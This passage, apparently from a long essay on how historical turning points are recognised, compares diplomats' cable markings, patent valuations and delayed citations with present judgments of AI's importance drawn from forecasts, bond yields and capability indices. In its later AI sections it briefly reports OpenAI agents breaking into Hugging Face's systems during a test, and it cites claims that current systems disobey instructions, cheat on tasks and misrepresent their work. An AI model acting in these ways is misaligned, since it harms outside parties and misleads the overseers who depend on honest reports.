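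### A model that learned from the historians' choices

Risi and colleagues also wanted to know how well anyone could have done with all the information available at the time. They built a machine learning model that used the markings, the other filing details and the text of every cable. The model was a rough version of Danto's ideal chronicler, who knows everything up to the present and nothing about the future.

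To make the text usable, they ran a program that groups words that tend to occur together into 500 topics and describes each cable as a mixture of those topics. One topic included "Iraq", "Baghdad" and "Saddam". They then trained a set of decision trees, which sort cables by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cable is secret and whether it is mostly about Iraq. The training method adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors.

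The researchers trained the model using the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978. They then fixed its settings and used it to score the cables of 1979 without giving it the historians' choices for that year.

Both methods give each cable a score, so the researchers had to decide how high a score must be for a cable to count as flagged. They chose the cut-off that best balanced precision (the share of flagged cables that historians chose) and recall (the share of chosen cables that were flagged). Finding that cut-off required the historians' choices for 1979, so the results slightly overstate how well both methods perform. The model also had an advantage over anyone alive in 1979, because it was trained on historians' choices for earlier years, which had not yet been made.

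### The results for 1979

Historians chose 168 of the 321,654 cables sent in 1979.

| | Senders' markings | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Misses | 151 | 141 |
| Correct dismissals | 320,733 | 321,313 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10% | 16% |

The model flagged more of the cables that historians later chose than the markings did, but its main improvement was raising fewer false alarms. The two methods found mostly different chosen cables, with only 3 in common. Together they found 41 of the 168 and missed about three-quarters.

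Historians chose 3 (9%) of the 32 cables that both methods flagged. That is no better than the model did by itself, so a high score from the markings seems to have added little once the model had picked a cable. But with only 32 cables, this could easily be chance.

### Why almost every flagged cable was a false alarm

The 2.2% precision depends as much on how few cables historians chose as on the senders' judgment, so it doesn't show that the senders had almost no idea what mattered.

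Historians chose 168 cables from 1979 and passed over 321,486, so the odds that they would choose a given cable, before considering its markings, were about 1 to 1,914. Of the cables they chose, 10.1% had a high score, compared with 0.23% of the others, so a chosen cable was about 43 times as likely to have a high score. Multiplying the starting odds by 43 gives odds of about 1 to 44 that they would choose a high-scoring cable, which matches the 17 to 753 in the table.

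The same markings would look very different if important cables were more common. The next table keeps the factor of 43 and changes only how many other cables there are for each chosen one:

| Other cables for each chosen cable | Precision of the markings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 50 | 46% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,914 (as in 1979) | 2.2% |

The senders are equally good judges in every row. Risi and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested the markings on samples from all seven years. On a scale where 1 means no errors of either kind, the markings scored at most 0.86 when historians had chosen half the cables in the sample, 0.33 when there were 50 other cables for each chosen one, and 0.05 with the full collection.

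For half of the cables they flagged to be important, the senders could have wrongly flagged only 17 of the 321,486 unimportant cables while still finding 17 chosen ones. That is about one false alarm per 19,000 unimportant cables, and hardly anyone judges anything that reliably. The trained model's factor was about 299, seven times that of the markings, but most of the cables it flagged were still unimportant.

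Press accounts of the study made the senders look worse than they were. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) stressed that the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to enter the official record than the lowest-scoring ones. In Bloomberg Opinion's *We Are Living in Historic Times. Or Are We?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the same comparison to argue that the senders had done better than chance "but not a lot better". But the average cable had less than a 0.09% chance of selection, so a difference of four points is more than forty times the average.

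Whether false alarms matter depends on how the model is used. Scientific American reports that with a much lower cut-off, the model could discard 96% of the cables and keep 80% of the ones historians chose. At those rates, an archivist working on 1979 would have about 12,900 cables to read instead of 321,654. Only about 134 of them, or 1%, would be ones that historians chose, but the archivist would still save months of work. The same false alarms would do much more harm if a government changed its foreign policy in response to each of the 12,900 cables.

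### A cable about hiring

One cable that historians chose for the official record was part of a review of a State Department policy against hiring gay people. The model gave it the second-lowest score of all the chosen cables it assessed. The sender had filed it as an unclassified administrative cable. It was also the only cable of its kind chosen for 1973 to 1979, so the model had no similar choice to learn from. Risi and colleagues write that scholars can now see it as reflecting an important moment in the history of gay rights.

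This is a miss, but it doesn't show that the sender thought the matter trivial. Even someone who cared deeply about the policy would have had no reason to mark a message about staffing as secret or urgent. The cable's importance also depends partly on what has happened since, including a change in what historians study, so a historian compiling the official record in 1979 might well have left it out.

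The markings produced false positives for a similar reason. Among the cables that historians did not choose, the researchers looked at the 25 that ranked highest by their markings. Almost all were secret, and many were marked "Cherokee" or "flash". The top two reported very sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. A president who confides in an ambassador wants the conversation kept secret whether or not anything comes of it.

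The model could sometimes correct for this because it also used each cable's subject. In 1979, the year Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq, the embassy in Baghdad sent a cable titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge". The cable wasn't marked urgent and went to many readers, but the model ranked it in the top 0.03% of cables, mainly because of its subject.

### Were the senders really wrong 98% of the time?

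Counting individual cables probably understates how well diplomats recognized important events. An important event usually produces many cables, and historians print only a sample. Suppose a revolution leads an embassy to send 500 urgent cables, and historians print ten. The embassy was right about the revolution every time, but this method gives it 10 hits and 490 false alarms, a precision of 2%.

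The researchers checked how much this affected their model. Of its 173 false alarms, 83 concerned the same subjects as its hits, such as the negotiations between Egypt and Israel. If all 83 count as hits, 110 of the 200 flagged cables were right, and the model's precision rises from 13.5% to 55%. The higher figure is too generous, because a cable about an important negotiation can still contain nothing of interest, but 13.5% is too harsh. The researchers also tried counting a cable as a hit if its text merely resembled a printed one, which hardly changed the precision.

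They did not report a similar count for the markings. If one in ten of the 753 false alarms concerned an event that the official record covers, precision would be about 12% instead of 2.2%. The official record also includes memoranda and telephone transcripts, so historians may have documented an event with one of those and left out every cable about it.

The historians' choices are an imperfect standard in other ways too. Emily Erikson, a sociologist at Yale who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that inclusion depended on the subjective judgment of a few historians. They could not have read all 1.95 million cables, and they selected them for volumes planned by subject. Taylor and Howard's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume XXVIII*, for instance, covers how the Carter administration organized its foreign policy, so a cable about reforming the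 diplomatic service could be included there. A cable on a subject without a volume presumably had less chance of being included. The historians may also have searched for cables marked secret or urgent, which would make the senders look better at judging importance than they were.

The biggest problem with applying this evidence to turning points is that a cable can be important without marking one. Officials mark a cable "flash" to get a quick reply, not to predict that history will change course, and historians print many documents about events that changed little. So the 2.2% figure doesn't estimate how often people are right when they announce a new era. But if real turning points are very rare, the same arithmetic means that even people who judge them well will have many more false alarms than hits.

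Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was, on balance, "substantively correct", though they accept that their results contradict the claim that nothing about historical importance is predictable. Their evidence fits the distinction between knowing that something is a turning point and estimating the odds sensibly. Nobody in 1979 could have picked out the 168 cables, but the markings improved the odds by a factor of 43 and the model by a factor of about 300. The historian Matthew Connelly, one of the researchers, drew a harsher conclusion from the false alarms, telling Scientific American that "there's a kind of narcissism of the present".

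### Share prices and patents

Patents are also judged twice. Investors react when a company receives one, and inventors later cite it if their own work builds on it. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) compared the two judgments for about 1.8 million American patents from 1926 to 2010.

The US Patent Office issues patents on Tuesdays. For each patent, the researchers took the change in the company's share price from Tuesday to Thursday and subtracted the change in the overall market. Share prices vary only slightly more in the days after a patent is issued than at other times, and from this difference the researchers estimated that patents account for about 1.5% of the variation in those days.

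They therefore had to filter out the noise by making assumptions about it. They assumed that a patent is never worth less than nothing, so a patent gets a small positive value even if the shares fell. Investors also know about many applications in advance and expect a little over half of them to succeed, so the share price moves by less than the patent's full value. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and the filter attributes a 0.3% rise to a patent. That $3 million rise reflects only the 44% of the value that investors had not already counted on, so the patent's estimated value is $6.8 million. The median estimate was $3.2 million in 1982 prices.

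Investors quickly recognized some important patents. When Genex, a biotechnology company, received a patent on a type of engineered protein in August 1990, its shares rose 67% more than the market in three days. Later patents have cited the Genex patent 775 times. Amazon's shares rose 34% in two days in November 2001 after it patented a way of recommending products based on the contents of a customer's shopping cart.

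The two judgments agreed only weakly across all the patents. Among patents in the same field and year, one with roughly twice as many later citations had an estimated value about 13% higher. Most of this difference came from differences between companies. It fell to about 0.3% when Kogan and colleagues compared patents that the same company received in the same year. Investors were apparently much better at identifying companies with good patents than at identifying the good patents within a company.

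Part of this weakness comes from the method. If a company receives 20 patents on one Tuesday, each gets a twentieth of their total estimated value, so the estimates cannot distinguish the best from the worst. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation*, show that the filter also undervalues the most valuable patents and overvalues the least valuable ones. It therefore understates differences between groups of patents, and the real link with citations may be stronger than the 0.3% estimate. They consider the estimates sound for other purposes, such as using a patent's value to predict later outcomes, if researchers allow for the extra uncertainty.

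The small link seems to be real. Kogan and colleagues gave each patent a random date from the same year and repeated the calculation 500 times. The link averaged zero across these runs, and the result from the correct dates was well outside their range.

Investors' reactions and later citations also measure different things. A patent can make a company rich by blocking competitors even if it contains little new science. In 2001 IBM patented a system for reserving a place in the queue for an aeroplane lavatory. IBM's shares fell slightly over the following three days, and the company later stopped paying to keep the patent. But other patents have cited it 21 times, more often than at least four-fifths of that year's patents have been cited. A historian who relied on citations would say that investors had missed an important invention.

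### Papers that nobody cited for decades

Scientists sometimes overlook a paper for decades and then start citing it heavily. Researchers call these papers "sleeping beauties". Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among more than 22 million papers published since 1900.

Earlier researchers had set fixed limits, such as a minimum number of years with few or no citations. Ke and his colleagues instead gave every paper a score. On a graph of citations per year, they drew a straight line from the year of publication to the paper's best year. For each year in between, they measured how far the actual number of citations fell below the line, divided this by the actual number (or by one, if the paper had no citations), and added up the results. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores zero. A paper that gets no citations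 for ten years and then reaches its peak of 10 scores 45, and the same peak after twenty years without citations gives a score of 95.

They dated a paper's awakening to the year when its citations were furthest from the line. These are five of the fifteen papers with the highest scores:

| Paper | Published | Awakened | Years asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson on fitting lines and planes to points | 1901 | 2002 | 101 |
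| Freundlich on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 96 |
| Wilson on statistical inference | 1927 | 1999 | 72 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 | 59 |
| Hummers and Offeman on making graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 49 |

Some of these papers could hardly have looked important when they appeared. The 1958 recipe for graphitic oxide became a convenient starting point for making material similar to graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, only after physicists isolated graphene in 2004. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a karate club that split in two attracted little attention for about thirty years, until network researchers began using his data to test their methods. Among the thousand highest-scoring papers, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own field, so the first readers were often right that a paper had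 little bearing on their work.

Citations are also a poor measure of whether anyone noticed a paper. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued in a paper that quantum mechanics was incomplete, and Niels Bohr published a reply within months. Leading physicists knew the paper well for decades before many others had a reason to cite it.

Ke and colleagues conclude that sleeping beauties are "far from exceptional", because their scores shade gradually into those of ordinary papers with no natural dividing line. But a paper needs a score of only about 33 to enter the top 1%. The paper that waited ten years for 10 citations would qualify, so 99% of papers had a less delayed or less dramatic awakening than that. *["Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences](#)* 

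According to a 2016 paper, well-cited papers are usually recognized within three to five years, and delayed recognition is fairly rare. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that a deeply sleeping paper's chance of ever waking falls steeply the longer it sleeps.

These findings suggest that scientists need only a few years to recognize much of the work they will later value. But early citations lead to later ones, because people find papers through other papers' references, so the two are not independent judgments. A good paper that nobody happened to cite at first may have stayed unnoticed. Ke and his colleagues also left out papers with no citations, about 12.8 million of the 35.2 million in the database. Most of these probably deserved no attention, but nobody can yet tell which ones will be recognized later.

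Later judges can also disagree. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) scored 852,919 papers for delayed recognition twice, first using citations from other papers and then using citations from patents. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.09, where 1 would mean they ranked the papers in the same order. Papers that other scientists were slow to cite were therefore hardly more likely than the rest to be cited late in patents.

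Historians share a profession and look for similar things, so they may disagree less than scientists and inventors do. Risi and colleagues ask how far scholars agree about which records are historic, but they had only one set of choices. If a second team of historians compiled its own record of 1979, some of the 753 false alarms would probably become hits, and some of the 151 misses would become cables that the senders had rightly treated as routine.

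## How the importance of AI is being judged now

Nobody can yet check today's judgments about artificial intelligence against what happened later, as government historians could with the diplomats' judgments of 1979. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that converses and writes text and computer code, only in November 2022, and most of the consequences are still to come. But survey answers, public statements, market prices and statistics already provide plenty of evidence of what people think.

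### As important as electricity, or as farming?

The pollsters of 1946 never asked Americans whether the atomic bomb had begun a new age. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions, has asked something close to that about AI. It regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, and members of the public. In the summer of 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked how likely AI was to reach various levels of impact on society by 2040. The levels come from a scale that the writer Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies, on which credit cards count as a "technology of the decade", or level 7. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has these average answers for the higher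 levels:

| Level by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts gave AI a 70% chance of mattering at least as much as electricity by 2040, and a 35% chance of mattering at least as much as farming. The farming figure had been 32% the year before, judging by the first survey's results as quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Among people who answered both surveys, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

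The experts behind these averages disagreed a lot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the working paper on the panel's first surveys, attributes about half the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. It also reports that most of the forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims about imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

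The public rated AI as less important than the experts did and also viewed it less favourably. 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Two-thirds of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Most of the public group had taken part in earlier research, and the institute reweights their answers to represent the country. They are probably more interested in such questions than other Americans are, so a typical American may have given even less thought to AI's importance.

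Most other polls measure how people feel about AI. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2025 about the growing use of AI in daily life, half said it made them more concerned than excited. As with the bomb in 1946, that answer doesn't show how large they think the change is. Someone may be concerned about AI because they expect it to transform the economy, or because their children are using it to cheat at school.

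### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Some of the experts' predictions can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. One question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the contest's gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

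A single result like this can mislead, because the institute picked it out for being surprising. The tournament had 172 questions, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave each of 172 events a 2.3% chance should expect about four to happen. But another example comes from METR, a research organization that measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. When the 2026 survey opened, the best system could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had already risen by more than four-fifths of the amount experts expected over eight months.

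In another 2026 post, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. Benchmarks are standard sets of test problems, so they measure what AI can do, and experts could underestimate that without underestimating how much AI will change society. An engineer in 1785 could have greatly underestimated how many threads a machine would spin, yet been right about how soon most English people would notice its effects.

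The median expert in the first surveys also gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result on one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. If the proof survives checking, the experts will have been right that such a result was likely, but it will have come surprisingly early, after one year when their forecast allowed up to fifteen.

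### The people building AI

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, claimed in a June 2025 post called "The Gentle Singularity" that a turning point had already passed: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). He expected the 2030s to be wildly different from any earlier time, but thought people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He thought living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable", because each wonder soon becomes routine.

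If Altman is right that AI's takeoff feels gentle, his readers can't tell by looking around whether it is happening, because for some years the world would look much the same whether or not AI was taking off. His dated predictions are easier to check. He said that 2026 would probably bring systems that can come up with new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world. He also wrote that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was well within reach, the same promise Lewis Strauss made about electricity in 1954.

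Altman needs enormous sums to build data centres, and in another post that year he wrote that he saw no reason for the exponential growth of investment in AI to stop soon. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in Faster, Please!, is sympathetic to technology but calls him "hardly a disinterested observer". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) criticizes many of his statements for reading like pitches. Fichet's letter on printing also promoted his own press, but it was still broadly right.

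Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, thinks the change is as large but much more dangerous. In January 2026 he wrote that humanity was entering a "rite of passage" that would test who we are as a species (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). By September he wanted the industry to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its next generation. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's software agents, which were supposed to be taking a test, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

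Amodei's call for governments to slow his own industry may be less against his interest than it looks, because he proposes a coordinated slowdown, which he says would give companies time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. This matters because courts and historians usually trust testimony more when it goes against the speaker's interest. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for selling shares to the public. Investors can take a warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control as a sign that it is powerful. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes reactions to Amodei's essay that range from calling it a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale to calling it a plan that is nowhere near strong enough. In *We Must Pace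 the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei admits that a company in the lead can pull others towards safer habits but also speeds up the whole field.

The politicians who rejected a slowdown also thought AI was important. Alberto reports that President Trump dismissed the idea with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Trump and Amodei disagree about what to do, and perhaps about the danger, but both have judged the change to be very large.

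A broader group made a more careful case in September 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers whether AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, and says that if this happened, it "could be the most consequential technological development in history". The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Four list a post at OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. The company authors signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The rest are mostly academics and policy researchers with no shares to sell through the paper, though several work for organizations whose purpose is to study or reduce the risks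 of AI, and those organizations become more important if AI does.

### Two kinds of sceptic

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known opposing view, the essay "AI as Normal Technology", in April 2025. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow process of people and organizations changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to rebuild the factories around the new machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace. They also doubt that test scores reveal much about real work, since the bar exam, for example, differs from what lawyers do in their jobs.

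Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they don't mean that it is unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet "normal". On Silver's scale, an AI as important as electricity would reach level 8, the level experts rated most likely. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Altman and Amodei mainly about speed and superintelligence. Even if they are right about both, AI could still be a turning point by 2060.

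Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts the technology itself. He argued in his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that the dominant method of building AI would not produce reliable reasoning by itself. AI has since kept improving on most tests, and on some measures the improvement has sped up. He has a better case on reliability. Chan and colleagues, who think AI may soon transform everything, concede that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

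The sceptics have interests as well. Narayanan and Kapoor published the book *AI Snake Oil* the year before their essay, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticizing the industry. They would lose some standing if the builders were right, though they have far less money at stake than Altman or Amodei.

### What interest rates imply

Bond traders have money at stake in both directions, and economists have looked for signs of AI in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead have no reason at all. If many savers came to believe either thing, borrowers would have to offer more to attract their money. A boom and an extinction would therefore both raise long-term rates. The simplest form of the theory is

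r = ρ + p + θg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is savers' impatience, p is the yearly chance of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption and θ measures how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction, growth of 2% and θ equal to 1, the rate is 3%. Growth of 10% that everyone expected would push it to 11%.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that markets were not expecting AI to transform the economy soon, because long-term real interest rates were low. They supported this with data from many countries, where these rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth.

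This is good evidence that investors were not confident of explosive growth, but much weaker evidence that they thought it impossible. Suppose savers give some chance to growth of 10% a year for thirty years, and otherwise expect 2%. With θ still equal to 1, the theory implies these rises in the rate on a thirty-year bond:

| Chance of 10% growth | Rise in the real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points |
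| 50% | 2.0 points |
| 100% | About 8 points |

The rise is small at first because savers mostly care about the futures in which they will need the money. A 10% chance of the greatest boom in history would add only a third of a percentage point, which changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide. London bond prices before 1914 were hard to read for the same reason.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoided part of this problem in a 2025 working paper, "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?", by studying American bond yields in the days around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this drop means that investors had lowered either their forecast of growth or the probability they gave to extremes such as extinction or an end to scarcity.

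It would be odd if a better AI system lowered people's expectations of AI. Perhaps investors had hoped for more from each release, or perhaps, with so few releases in the sample, other news moved yields in those weeks. Someone could have found a sensible explanation for a movement in either direction, as with the Canada Company's shares after the fall of Atlanta.

Companies' spending and bond yields suggest opposite judgments of AI's importance. Chan and colleagues report that the leading AI companies are investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. By that standard, investors have recognized the importance of AI far sooner than that of atomic energy, which attracted almost no money in 1939. The two measures may still be consistent, because a level 7 or 8 technology could repay that investment without raising economic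 growth to 10%.

### Dating the speed-up of 2024

AI researchers have much better figures than anyone in 1800 had for the British economy. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 15 points a year since then. The institute's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's measure of AI capabilities from October 2024.

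Epoch dated the change about 20 months after it happened, using data that ran to December 2025. The American recession committee took fifteen months to announce that a recession had ended in 2009, and economists took almost two centuries to date the break in British growth. The detection formula used for British output implies that a growth rate that nearly doubles should show up quickly unless the yearly figures are very noisy.

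The twenty-month lag is in measurement, and many people had judged AI to be important well before then. The measurement could also be wrong. Epoch AI warns that its estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain, and the size of the acceleration depends on that early slope. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found gains of 14 points a year for systems that "reason" at length before answering, starting in September 2024, and 6 for those that don't. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. But these measures use some of the same kinds of test, and companies train their systems to do well at mathematics and programming. If the tests happen to suit the new training methods, all three measures would speed up together, and their agreement wouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

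Epoch found that two straight lines with different slopes fitted the data best, so progress seems to have sped up once and then continued at a steady rate. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, the trend should keep curving upwards.

Amodei says that such a bend began in the summer of 2026. Epoch's steady 14 points a year doesn't support him, but a change that recent would hardly show yet. He has some support from METR, which, according to Globaia, published an independent assessment on 5 November 2026 estimating that progress at his company, Anthropic, had about doubled. The assessment covers only Anthropic and used unreleased models that outsiders can't test, and METR itself said that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

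The index also has the same weakness as cotton figures. It tracks the part of the change that is fastest and easiest to count, so its growth rate can double while most offices work as they did before.

### Does AI research sustain its own acceleration?

Whether AI proves about as important as electricity or more so may depend on how much it helps to improve itself. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They also report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. These are the company's own figures. Coding is only one part of research, so having AI write 80% of the code does not make research five times as fast.

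In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set out what it would take for recursive self-improvement to keep accelerating by itself, and compare the possible consequences with those of the Enlightenment. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a system of a given ability. The computing time needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

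Efficiency affects the discovery of further improvements through two feedback loops. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find, and more efficient methods produce more capable AI, which helps find improvements. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the results. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of researchers and computers, but if it is below 1, progress slows down unless their number keeps growing.

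Suppose that a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up discovery by 0.3% directly. It also makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%. This indirect effect adds 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4%, for a total of 0.7%. AI is helping its own development, but the total is still below the 1% threshold. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, the indirect effect would rise to 0.8% and the total to 1.1%. That would cross the threshold without any dramatic event, and nobody would notice without measuring each link.

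Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for the acceleration in AI research to sustain itself, one more point on the Epoch capability index would have to make that research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, so they conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. They think the figure has been rising and don't rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

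The 9% depends on reports of how much engineers at AI companies gain from AI. Compounded over a year in which the index rises 15 points, it implies that research becomes more than three and a half times as productive. That is a lot to infer from such reports. If they overstate the gains, the threshold is further away than it looks.

Chan and colleagues think the mechanism could have a larger effect. They consider what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. The outcome depends on r, which here stands for the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, growth in the automated workforce outweighs the increasing difficulty of new discoveries. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI. If those estimates held and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about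 five weeks.

Many things could hinder such an explosion. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Chan and colleagues report that the limited evidence weighs against an explosion if those tests have to get larger as the systems do. Some tasks may be hard to automate, training a large system can take three months, and the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly. They call the evidence "preliminary and sometimes mixed". The calculation also covers only research, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could improve rapidly at research while improving much less at most paid work.

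Adam Smith had no common measure of energy, and people trying to measure AI's importance now face a partly similar problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) observes that researchers still have no agreed measure of how far AI research has been automated. It proposes distinguishing the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. If only the second improved, the tasks that people still have to do would eventually limit progress. AI companies hold most of the data needed to tell the two apart.

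### The case that people understate AI

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), published on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody at the beginning of printing "had any real idea of the changes it would bring", and that the same was true of fossil fuels. He thought Americans had lived for decades without radical technological change and were psychologically unprepared for its return. If people could not imagine what printing would do, they may now be failing to imagine what AI will do.

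Cowen is mostly right that people living through a radical technological change don't understand where it will lead, but his claim that "no one" can predict even the medium-term results is too strong. Within twenty years of printing's arrival, Fichet and Filippo de Strata had each foreseen part of what it would do, and Brodie's 1946 forecasts about nuclear weapons held up for decades.

His examples also can't show whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate new technologies. Printing, fire and fossil fuels all turned out to have enormous effects, so anyone who failed to foresee those effects must have underestimated something. The speakers who celebrated the Atlantic cable in 1858 were just as ignorant of the future, but they overestimated the cable's effects and expected lasting peace. Cowen was arguing against confident predictions that AI would destroy humanity, and he did not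 conclude that people should raise their estimates of its importance. He recommended "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is unlikely. But he had already decided that AI was important, calling it "a truly major, transformational technological advance".

The classical economists' argument that growth must end is a closer parallel, and it was a good argument. Today's arguments against an intelligence explosion have much the same form, with computing power, data and hard-to-automate tasks in place of land. Coal overcame the limit on land, and synthetic training data or cheaper experiments might overcome the limits on AI. But historians remember Ricardo's argument because it failed. Dutch growth did stall, and economists and physicists have probably been right about most limits that nobody writes about. The parallel is a reason to doubt that a known obstacle will last, but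 it doesn't show that the obstacles to an intelligence explosion will be overcome.

Early farmers, and people in Britain before 1800, missed changes that were too slow to detect. Anyone can see AI's abilities improve by comparing this year's system with last year's, but its effects on the economy might also be too slow to detect. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organizations adapt, national statistics may show little for many years, and people may conclude that AI was a disappointment. The institute's question stops at 2040, only about seventeen years after ChatGPT became popular, and electricity would have looked less important at the same age than it does now.

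Experts have repeatedly expected less from AI than it achieved on tests. This forecasting record is the best evidence that AI's importance is being understated, because it involves the same technology and some of the same kinds of people. How far it applies to importance depends on whether better scores lead to wider changes, which the tests don't measure.

### The case that people overstate AI

Most things that people flag as important turn out to be minor, and the cables suggest that even good judges raise many false alarms because important things are rare. The names on Silver's scale allow a rough check of the forecasts for AI. A technology of the millennium should appear about once in a thousand years, which, taken literally, gives a 1.4% chance that one arrives in the fourteen years from 2026 to 2040. Experts gave AI alone a 35% chance of reaching that level or higher. To get from 1.4%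 to 35%, they would need evidence that is about 38 times as likely to appear if AI is such a technology as if it isn't.

That is demanding but not absurd, since the diplomats' markings were about that informative. The starting figure may also be too low, because the world has far more researchers than it had in most of the past thousand years. A random year is a poor comparison for one in which companies are spending more on AI than America spent on the atomic bomb and the moon landing. The cables are a poor match too because, unlike the panel's experts, the officials who marked them were not trying to forecast how much anything would change society.

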